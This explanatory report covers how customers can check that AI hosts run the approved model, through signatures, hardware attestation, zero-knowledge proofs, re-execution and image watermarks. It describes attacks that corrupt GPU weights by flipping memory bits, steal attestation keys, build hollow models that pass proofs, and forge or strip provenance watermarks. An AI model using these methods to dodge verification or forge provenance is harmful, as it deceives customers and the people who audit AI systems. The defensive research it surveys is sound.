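Sigstore's certificates last about ten minutes, which should have limited the damage. Users check most signatures much later, so they rely on a timestamp or log entry to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The forged signature was always the same, so one timestamp for it would also cover files the attacker wrote later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's developers fixed it the same day in their Go, Rust and Python software. The model-signing tool builds on the Python version, so its users should update.

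Signing model files doesn't help a customer who never sees them, because the host can still run a different model. Some hosts use hardware that can produce evidence of what it has loaded.

### Bits that flip after loading

Once software has copied a model into memory, the weights can change while the file on disk still passes every check. Rowhammer attacks can cause such changes. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. If a program reads the same rows fast enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of the bits there flip, even if the program doesn't have permission to access them.

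Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the type of processor that runs most image models. On an NVIDIA A6000, they flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked. They then used such flips to damage five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. A single flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

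The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, and the attack flipped the highest bit of the exponent. This multiplies any ordinary weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, and the numbers it produces can overwhelm the network's other values.

The attack requires the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on it. The attacker also has to find weak spots in the memory and get the victim's weights stored there. Error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off in these tests. Some cloud providers let customers turn it off, and using it can slow the card and reduce its usable memory.

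The GPUHammer tests did not include a denoiser or an image generator. A weight of 32,768 would probably ruin a denoiser's pictures badly enough for users to notice. Hiding a nodule would take a much more precise change, and the attacker can flip only the bits that happen to be weak. However, earlier research has shown that attackers can plant backdoors in models by flipping bits.

Error correction no longer rules out Rowhammer attacks on these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to their target much more often than the decoy rows they used to get past the memory's built-in protection. With error correction off, they produced 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. NVIDIA's error correction probably works on 16-byte blocks. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three can pass as correct data. On four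 card models, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and 2 blocks with three.

With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the computer this way. They didn't try to damage a model, but an attacker with that much control could rewrite the weights in memory.

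A host can guard against such changes by regularly hashing the weights in memory or reloading them from a file it has just checked. A customer who compares outputs with stored ones should easily detect damage as severe as GPUHammer's, but could miss a bit flip that hardly affects the test image.

### Tampering and the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe signatures or any other method. Its wording could cover changes to a model in memory as well as replacement of its file, but its reference to third parties doesn't obviously cover a host that substitutes a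 cheaper model.

The high-risk category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Some image reconstruction software could therefore fall under Article 15. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these rules to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current text of the Act may give different dates.

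## Proof of what ran, from secure hardware or cryptography

Like image services, text services can cheat by running a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers could detect this from the answers, focusing on quantised substitutes.

### What audits of the output miss

The team first trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, using 10,000 sample answers from each version. Across four models, the classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same approach had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores also differed little between versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. When asked what they were, models usually named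 their family correctly but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

Cai and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from the genuine model. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger ones, but a host could defeat it by sending only a fifth of the requests to a substitute model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a newer audit on 16 language models and tries to estimate the share of requests a service diverts.

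Mixing models should work equally well against image tests that compare batches, such as PromptLA, because a few substituted pictures barely change the average. It helps less against FARE, which tests each picture separately. The close benchmark scores also have a parallel in the backdoored denoisers. But the failure of the text classifiers doesn't extend to images. A picture contains far more numbers than an answer contains words, and FARE could detect quantised generators from their pictures.

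The most informative evidence in the study was the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. Many services don't return these probabilities, which also vary somewhat between chips and software versions. The nearest equivalent for a diffusion model would be its partly denoised images, which services don't normally return either. Cai and colleagues concluded that secure hardware offered the most robust check.

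### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrators. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software being loaded and signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The signed statement is an attestation. A user checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value.

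Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models on such hardware, points out a gap in this procedure. The processor measures the software at launch, and the server reads the weights from disk later, so an ordinary attestation would identify the server software but not the model. Tinfoil closes the gap by including the expected hash of the weights in the measurement, along with the code that enforces it.

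The hash is the root of a Merkle tree. Tinfoil divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups of 128 until one remains. A change to any block changes the root. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks but only four levels of grouped hashes, so the computer can check any one block quickly.

Tinfoil's published examples are language models, but the method treats weights simply as data. A white paper on confidential inference from Anthropic, the AI company, names image generators among the uses of such hardware. A request for a picture would go through these steps:

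1. Before launch, the host downloads a fixed version of the generator, puts its text encoder, denoising network and image decoder on one read-only disk, and publishes the root hash.
2. The protected machine starts with the root hash in its startup command. The processor measures the command along with the firmware and operating system, and signs the result.
3. As the server loads the weights, the operating system checks every block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data.
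4. The user's software requests the attestation and compares the measurement with the published one.
5. The user sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine, as Tinfoil describes in its documentation, and the picture comes back the same way.

The connection has to end there because otherwise the host could show the user a genuine attestation from one machine and send the prompt to another.

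Tinfoil prefers this arrangement to checking a signature on the model files, because a malicious host could alter the disk after the signature check. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. Loading a model takes about 80% longer on fast disks, but this normally happens only when the server starts. Cai and colleagues found that a small language model running in protected mode on an NVIDIA H100 produced 15% fewer words per second with one user and 3% fewer with 64 simultaneous requests.

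Attestation can also cover changes outside the weights. If the host changes the software inside the protected machine to add words to prompts or cut the number of denoising steps, the measurement changes. The user depends on someone having read the approved software and confirmed that it produces the published measurement. Attestation does not cover steps outside the machine. Prem, another provider, tells customers that attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling, load balancing or billing.

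The disk check also doesn't cover the weights once they are in the graphics card's memory, so it would not detect a bit that a Rowhammer attack flipped there.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a version for makers that want to keep their weights secret from the host. The model arrives encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Tinfoil also supports secret weights, but users who can't download the model can't calculate the root hash themselves. They can confirm that the model stays the same but not that it is the one the maker describes.

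### Stealing the signing key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory, where it records the data passing between them. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates for such a device were about $170,000.

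The processor encrypts this data, but SC Media reports that Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from them. The researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation. The researchers also used stolen keys to make AI programs running outside the protected environment appear to be running inside NVIDIA's version of it.

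Two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. TEE.fail showed that DDR5, which current servers use, is also vulnerable.

The chip makers regard physical attacks as outside what they promised to protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that such attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no fix. SC Media reports the same of Intel. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, NVIDIA's own description of its H100 protection excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

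That exclusion matters more for integrity than for many other uses of the hardware, because the customer suspects the host, and a host that owns its servers has all the physical access it needs. Attestation is still good evidence of what ran if the attacker is a remote intruder. It is fairly good evidence if the attacker is a reseller renting machines in someone else's data centre, unless the reseller has obtained a stolen key. A large host willing to open its own servers could defeat attestation.

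### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof lets the user rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the network's design and a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider returns the output and a proof. The user's software accepts the proof only if some set of weights matches the commitment and turns the given input into the given output.

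A network's layers mostly compute long sums of products, and many proof systems check these with a technique called sumcheck. Suppose g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, and the provider claims that g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) + g(1, 1) = 9.

1. The provider adds over y only and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker sets x to 0 and to 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The provider sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10. With y at 0 and 1, this gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
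3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, for which 16y + 10 is 58, and confirms that g(5, 3) is also 58.

A provider that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different straight line in the first step. Two different lines meet at most once, so a random x would almost certainly expose the lie later. This saves no work with four terms, but each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 steps. In a real proof, the final value depends on the secret weights, and the provider uses the commitment to prove that value without revealing them.

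Some functions in a network, such as the exponential, are awkward to write as sums and products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that provers handle these with a table of all valid input-output pairs, and prove that every pair they used is in the table.

### Why the weights become whole numbers

Proofs use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so they cannot directly represent the decimals in an ordinary network. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) stores each value as a whole number with a scale factor. With a factor of 1,024, for example, 0.7 becomes 717 and 0.3 becomes 307. Multiplying them gives 220,119, and dividing by 1,024 and rounding gives 215, which stands for 0.20996 instead of 0.21.

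The conversion can be accurate enough for practical use. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 3D-UNet, a network that outlines kidneys and tumours in scans, averaged 86.17% accuracy before conversion and 86.18% after. But the converted network is a different set of numbers, so a proof about it does not establish anything exact about the original. The maker therefore has to approve the converted version and publish a commitment to it.

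### What a proof costs

ZKTorch can produce proofs for several kinds of image model, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Chen and colleagues measured it on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory.

| Network | Task | Input | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 224 × 224 pixels | 1.7 hours | 63 seconds | 85 KB |
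| RetinaNet | Object detection | 800 × 800 pixels | 14.7 hours | 20 minutes | 99 KB |
| 3D-UNet | Segmentation | 128 × 128 × 128 scan | 6.6 days | 4 hours | 1.4 MB |
| SDXL | Generation | 4 × 4 noise grid | 19.2 hours | 17 minutes | 146 MB |

The SDXL figure is for a picture only 32 pixels across, which starts from a 4 by 4 grid. SDXL normally starts from a 128 by 128 grid, which has 1,024 times as many positions. The time also appears to cover only one denoising step, which took 12.3 of the 19.2 hours. Thirty steps at that rate would take about 15 days. For comparison, *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 takes 13 seconds to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 picture on one H100, without a proof.

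Proving the output of a smaller network takes much less computation. noze cites a system that proves a VGG-16 classifier's output for a 32 by 32 pixel photograph in 2.2 seconds on one processor core.

Proofs are slow partly because they often use numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. Xia and colleagues add that the prover must account for every intermediate value in the network, which can take far more memory than the weights.

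Recent improvements have benefited language models most. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that proves which committed model produced a response. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights on one H100. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. If a diffusion model had the same overhead, the 13-second picture would take 15 to 21 minutes to prove. Two months before FlashProve's release, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product.

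Faster proofs can require lower numerical precision. Attestable, a start-up, proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze notes that it first converts the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. A customer who had paid for full precision would receive a valid proof that a quantised version ran.

### Cheaper proofs that cover less

A provider can save money by proving only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider first fixes the values that pass between a language model's layers, then proves only a random selection of layers. Quantisation usually changes every layer, so checking any one of them should reveal it. If the provider changed only one layer out of 40, checking four would catch the change 10% of the time.

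*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the full proof with spot checks on individual values inside the network. For a language model with 7 billion weights, a full proof took 388 seconds, while committing to the values for spot checks took 5.8 milliseconds. The spot checks depend on an assumption about how well the internal values of different models can be told apart, which makes their security weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

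Two systems attach proofs to generated pictures. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) proves the computation of only selected layers of a generator, so changes to the other layers could go unnoticed. *PP-Mark* (2026) proves that a picture carries a watermark made with a valid secret key. Its proof does not include the diffusion process, so it would not show that the approved weights made the picture.

### A valid proof for a hollow model

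Gong and colleagues found a way for a provider to mislead customers even with a complete proof. Many layers in a model add their result to their input. If the provider sets certain weights to zero, such a layer adds nothing and passes its input on unchanged. A provider can advertise a large model, fill most of it with these layers, and answer requests by running only the small model inside. The output is exactly the same as the large model's, so the proof is valid.

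Image generators also use layers of this kind, so the trick should work on them too. It requires the provider to choose the weights and keep them secret. If the maker publishes a commitment to the approved weights, a host can't replace them with hollow ones. As with a file hash, the user needs to get the commitment from the maker, not the host.

The starting noise of a diffusion model is also an input, so the proof should cover how it was generated, for example from a seed that the customer supplied. The TrajPrint experiments showed that someone with the weights can search for noise that leads to a chosen picture. Without this check, a host could steer the result that way and still prove truthfully that the approved model produced it.

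### Running the request again

An auditor with the approved weights can skip the proof and repeat the request with the same prompt, settings and seed. This often takes less computing time than checking a proof. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a language model took 41 seconds and verifying the proof took 0.18 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds.

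The auditor can choose which requests to check after the host has answered them, so the host can't recognise the tests in advance. If a host uses a cheaper model for 10% of its pictures and every substitution is detectable, an auditor who repeats 29 randomly chosen requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who checks 1% of requests reaches 29 after about 2,900 pictures and adds about 1% to the computing.

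Verification is difficult because machines that run the same model faithfully can still produce different outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several language-model services and ran the same models themselves, always choosing the most probable next word to remove randomness. The full answers never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in how graphics cards calculate and in the providers' software. *DiFR* (2025) is one attempt to verify language models despite such differences.

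Images usually shift by small amounts, unlike text, where one different word can change everything after it. The auditor can therefore set a tolerance, as when comparing stored outputs. A diffusion model may need a wider tolerance because differences can grow over many denoising steps.

The whole-number arithmetic used for proofs could solve this problem, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as they fit in the available space. Gong and colleagues note that, with fixed rounding rules and a committed seed, the same input and weights always give the same output. A maker could release an approved whole-number version of an image model, and auditors could require the host's outputs to match that version's exactly. The host would have to run that version for customers too, even if it were slower on the host's chips.

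### Choosing between them

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 3% to 15% in one language-model test | 70 to 95 times normal running for FlashProve; hours or days for the image models in ZKTorch | One more run for each request audited |
| Whom the user must trust | The chip maker, whoever reviewed the software, and anyone with physical access | The source of the commitment and the proof software | The auditor |
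| Who needs the weights | The protected machine | The provider | The provider and the auditor |
| What remains unproved | Later changes in memory and steps outside the machine | Anything outside the proved calculation | Requests nobody audited and changes within the tolerance |

A hospital that has its own copy of a denoiser can check the output by rerunning a sample of scans, so it doesn't need a proof. Proofs are more useful when the weights must stay secret and the customer trusts neither the host nor its hardware. The provider can limit proofs to the requests an auditor selects afterwards, but at FlashProve's rates, proving 1% of requests would add 70% to 95% to the total computing cost.

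For a commercial image service, the most practical choice today is probably to attest every request and re-execute some of them. If the host signed false attestations with a stolen key, an auditor who regenerated some of its images could still discover that it had substituted another model.

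## Provenance marks on generated images

Few users of image generators will ever check an attestation or a cryptographic proof. They are more likely to come across a provenance mark, which is either a signed record attached to the picture or a hidden signal in the picture itself. The marks in use today identify a company or service and reveal very little about the model's weights, although a user might reasonably take one as a sign that the right model made the picture.

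### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Each record is metadata stored in the image file alongside the pixels, and it can include the date and the tool that made the file. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard, so a credential doesn't by itself mean that AI made the picture.

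The program that creates an image puts a hash of it in a provenance record and signs the record, so changing even one pixel later breaks the match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry describing what it changed.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) states that the company has attached provenance metadata since 2024, starting with images from DALL-E 3. It also states that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or converting it to another format, can remove the metadata.

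The host of an online service normally signs the credentials for its images. If the host replaced its generator with a cheaper one, its software could attach the same record as before, and every signature would still be valid. Unlike a signature on the model files, a credential covers only what the host states about the picture.

### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID embeds a watermark in the content itself. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a signal that people can't see but a matching detector can still find after cropping, compression, filtering or screenshotting. SynthID also works on video, audio and text.

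In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and in July it extended them to audio. It uses both credentials and watermarks because a credential can hold more information but a watermark is more likely to survive.

Both companies offer public checkers. OpenAI's checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks only for marks from OpenAI's own tools. Google opened a separate website in October. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to recognise content from Google and its industry partners. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site covers four companies and bars bulk queries. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that it will "soon" work with Apple's models.

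According to OpenAI, a positive result means that its tools generated or exported the content, which may still be inaccurate or edited. A real photograph retouched in ChatGPT might therefore carry the mark too. A negative result is inconclusive because the image may be older than the marks, may have lost them through editing or compression, or may come from another company's generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image tools have little reason to adopt such marks.

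Google and OpenAI put the SynthID watermark on pictures from different generators, so the mark can't depend on one particular set of weights. A customer who finds it learns which company's tools handled the picture, but not whether the company used the model version the customer paid for.

### A pattern in the starting noise

Researchers have also developed marks that enter the picture during generation. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a network called the decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. The process starts with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are positive and half negative. A method called Gaussian Shading hides a message in their signs. With a 64-bit message and 16,384 starting numbers, it works like this:

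1. The owner repeats the message 256 times, which gives one bit for each starting number.
2. The owner combines these bits with a secret string of random bits, flipping a message bit wherever the secret bit is 1. The result looks random to anyone without the secret.
3. For each position, the software draws a random number and makes it positive for a 1 and negative for a 0.
4. The model generates the picture from these numbers as usual.
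5. To read the message, a checker converts the picture back into a latent and runs the denoising process backwards to estimate the starting numbers. The checker then reads their signs, reverses the secret flips and takes a majority vote among the 256 copies of each bit.

Suppose one message bit is 1, and the secret bits at three of its positions are 0, 1 and 1. The owner stores 1, 0 and 0, so the signs are plus, minus and minus. If the checker recovers plus, minus and plus, reversing the flips gives 1, 1 and 0, and the majority is still 1. With 256 copies, if each recovered sign had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion times.

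The numbers still follow a bell curve, so the marked pictures should look as good as unmarked ones. The checker doesn't need the prompt, because running the generation process backwards with an empty prompt is accurate enough.

A checker can run the generation process backwards without having exactly the same model. This helps the checker trace pictures, but it makes the mark useless for testing the generator's integrity. A fine-tuned or quantised copy of the generator can start from the same marked noise, and its pictures will normally contain the same message. Experiments on forgery have shown that even a different generator can produce the mark.

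### Marks in the decoder

People can easily remove a separate marking step from a model they run themselves. Kim, Min and colleagues (2023) note in *WOUAF* that users of Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code. Stable Signature, a method from Meta, avoids this by building the marking into the model's weights. It fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture the decoder produces contains a fixed message.

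Kim and colleagues developed a similar method that gives each user a slightly different decoder. A small network turns the user's 32-bit identifier into factors that multiply the decoder's weights. Another network recovered 98% to 99% of the bits from the generated images, about the same as for Stable Signature. Preparing a copy took less than a second, compared with up to a minute for Stable Signature. Each user's copy has a different hash, which complicates checks on the model file because the distributor would have to sign each copy separately.

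Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that an attacker can remove Meta's mark by fine-tuning the model, without harming the quality of its pictures. This is a serious weakness in a mark meant to trace pictures. But a missing mark might seem to be useful evidence of tampering, like a broken fragile watermark.

A missing mark could indicate a problem with the service in a narrow set of circumstances. For example, a customer might request a picture directly from a service whose approved decoder always adds the mark, and receive the file exactly as the service sent it. This rules out most innocent reasons for a missing mark, such as compression by a social media site, so the service probably used a different decoder or altered the picture before sending it.

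The mark's presence is much weaker evidence that nobody has changed the model. Changing the denoising network or the text encoder would leave the decoder and its mark unchanged. A host could even attach the marked decoder to a cheaper denoising network, as long as both used the same kind of latent. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model specifically to remove the mark, so their result doesn't show that other changes to the decoder would break it.

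### Copying a genuine mark

Anyone who can run the denoising process backwards can copy a mark in the starting noise. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this with a single marked picture and the forger's own diffusion model. In reprompting, the forger recovers the noise and generates a new picture from it with a different prompt. A forger could use this to blame a company for an offensive picture. In imprinting, the forger slightly changes a real photograph until running the process backwards gives the stolen noise, which could make a genuine news photograph look AI-generated.

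Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, tested the reprompting attack on six earlier watermarks, including Gaussian Shading. The attacker doesn't know which model made the original image and uses a different one. Between 91% and 100% of the forgeries passed as genuine. For integrity testing, this means the watermarks almost always failed to detect that a different model had been substituted.

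CSGuard makes the noise harder to recover without a secret matrix A. Partway through generation, the software takes the model's current estimate of the finished latent, z, and calculates y = Az, a shorter list of numbers. It then adjusts every later estimate so that multiplying it by A still gives y:

z′ = z − A†(Az − y)

A† is the pseudoinverse of A, which makes the adjustment as small as possible. For example, if a latent has only two numbers, A might add them. If the estimate is (2, 1) when the software calculates y, then y is 3. If a later estimate is (4, 1), the sum is 5, which is 2 too many, so the software subtracts 1 from each number to get (3, 0). The checker applies the same kind of correction when running the process backwards. A forger without A can't make this correction, so they recover the noise less accurately.

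With this defence, the forgery success rate fell to 28.12%, while every genuine picture still passed. The checker recovered 96% of the message bits from genuine pictures and 70% from forgeries. The correction added less than 1% to the generation time.

The test was probably small, because the published success rates are all rounded multiples of 1/32. If 9 of 32 forgeries passed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable to a forger who uses the same model as the victim, which is a significant gap for generators that anyone can download.

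### Reporting forgeries as well as rejecting them

A rejected forgery usually looks like an ordinary picture without a mark, so the owner never learns of the attack. *Reject and Report* presents Tripwire-WM, a system that detects the forgery and raises an alarm. It leaves the mark in the signs of the starting noise values and uses their sizes to store a short description of the picture, which a secret network calculates. If a forger copies the noise from a picture of a dog to make a picture of a street fight, the stored description still matches the dog rather than the fight.

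The description has to be in the noise before the model generates the picture, so the system first generates a draft, calculates the draft's description, writes it into the noise, and generates the final picture from the same signs. This presumably takes about twice the computation of generating one picture.

To store a bit, the system either keeps a number's size or moves it to the percentile equally far on the other side of the median. For example, a size of 0.39, at the 30th percentile, would stay there for one value of the bit and move to 1.04, at the 70th percentile, for the other. This leaves the overall distribution of sizes unchanged, so someone without the key can't tell that they contain a message. The checker knows the original sizes from the key and can work out which ones the system moved. Running the process backwards is inexact, so the system uses an error-correcting code.

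Wang and colleagues tested Tripwire-WM against forgers who had the owner's model. It accepted none of the imprinted photographs and at most 1.8% of the reprompted pictures. SemBind, an earlier defence, accepted up to 55.0% of the imprinted photographs and up to 46.2% of the reprompted pictures. Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures, with a limit of one false match per million unmarked pictures. Another earlier method, which measures how far the recovered noise has drifted, flagged at most 24% of reprompted pictures but almost every blurred genuine picture.

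These results assume that forgers can't submit pictures to the checker. Google and OpenAI let the public submit pictures to theirs, and a company that offered Tripwire-WM through a similar website would give forgers a way to test their attempts. The description network also has to stay secret, and Wang and colleagues note that its secrecy has no cryptographic guarantee.

### One mark for origin and another for edits

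Xie, Zhou and colleagues built *Dual-Guard* (April 2026) for Stable Diffusion 2.1. It combines a robust origin mark with a signal that changes when someone edits the picture. The origin mark is a 64-bit message in the starting noise, as in Gaussian Shading. After denoising, a second network adds a faint pattern to the finished latent, and the decoder turns the result into a picture. The owner converts this picture back into a latent and keeps it as a reference of about 64 kilobytes.

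Suppose a news agency receives a picture that supposedly came from this service. The service looks up the record for that picture and makes three checks:

1. It recovers the message from the starting noise. The threshold is 99.5% of the bits, so in practice all 64 have to match.
2. It reads the second pattern from the whole picture. Reprompting keeps the message in the noise but produces a different finished latent, so only about half the bits of the second pattern match, as they would by chance.
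3. It divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 blocks and compares each block with the stored reference. A cluster of poorly matching blocks indicates a local edit.

Xie and colleagues tested 2,400 pictures in each of four conditions. The last condition was DiffEdit, which uses a diffusion model to change part of a picture according to a new prompt.

| Picture | Rejected | Flagged as altered | Origin mark found |
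|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Reprompted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edited locally | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Edited with DiffEdit | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

The origin mark survived nearly all the local edits, so it couldn't have revealed them. Checks on the whole picture alone would have missed 97.5% of those edits.

Dual-Guard is better at detecting that an image was edited than at locating the edit. The edits covered 13% of the picture on average, but the system marked 54% as suspicious. The marked area included most of the edited area, except when the edit added text, in which case it included less than half.

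The second pattern also affects image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio between pictures with and without it was 26.8 dB, a typical difference of about 12 of the 255 brightness levels. The false alarm rates are for untouched pictures, and the local edits that triggered alarms included blurring and JPEG compression, so a website that recompressed the whole picture might set off an alarm without any dishonest editing. The system also depends on how the stored references are created. When Xie and colleagues created them differently but kept the same thresholds, the system rejected every genuine picture.

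Some alternatives don't need a stored copy of the picture. *TAG-WM* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts both marks in the starting noise and uses a known random pattern to locate edits. About 15% of that pattern's bits are read incorrectly even in an unedited picture, compared with about half in an edited area, so the system looks for clusters of errors. *VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark for any image, including photographs. If nobody has changed the marked file, its owner can remove the mark and recover the original pixels exactly.

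### Legal duties to mark images

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The European Commission says Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extension came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July.

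The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. The exemption probably covers many denoisers, but a network that adds invented detail to a photograph might not qualify. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces voluntary compliance guidance. Faegre Drinker explains that the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, which fits OpenAI's combination of signed metadata and a watermark.

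California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put hidden information in their images, including the provider's name and the system's name and version number. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The version number comes closer to identifying the model than a general "AI-generated" mark, but it is the provider's own statement. The EU rule concerns whether people can recognise AI-generated content, so a provider can comply with it while running an altered model.

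### Four combinations of model and picture

Suppose an advertising firm buys pictures from a service that promises to use a particular generator at full precision. The service attaches Content Credentials and uses both Dual-Guard marks. The host may secretly have switched to a quantised copy of the generator, and someone may later have painted a person out of one of the pictures.

| Generator | Picture | Content Credentials | Origin mark | Comparison with stored reference |
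|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | As issued | Valid | Found | Match |
| Approved | Person removed | Missing or no longer matching | Usually found | Mismatch around the edit |
| Quantised | As issued | Valid | Found | Match |
| Quantised | Person removed | Missing or no longer matching | Usually found | Mismatch around the edit |

For an unedited picture from the approved generator, the valid marks show that the service issued it and that nobody has noticeably changed it since. After the edit, the origin mark still links the picture to the service, but it is no longer evidence that the service issued the content as shown.

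The results are the same for the quantised generator, because the host's software still signs its pictures and supplies the marked starting noise. The stored reference doesn't help either, because the service makes it from the quantised generator's picture. In both cases, the marks correctly identify the service but don't reveal the switch.

A credential could expose the switch if the signing key existed only inside an attested machine that signed only pictures made with the approved weights. The firm could then use a picture's signature to check that the approved model made it, unless someone had stolen the key. OpenAI doesn't describe its credentials as tied to a model in this way.
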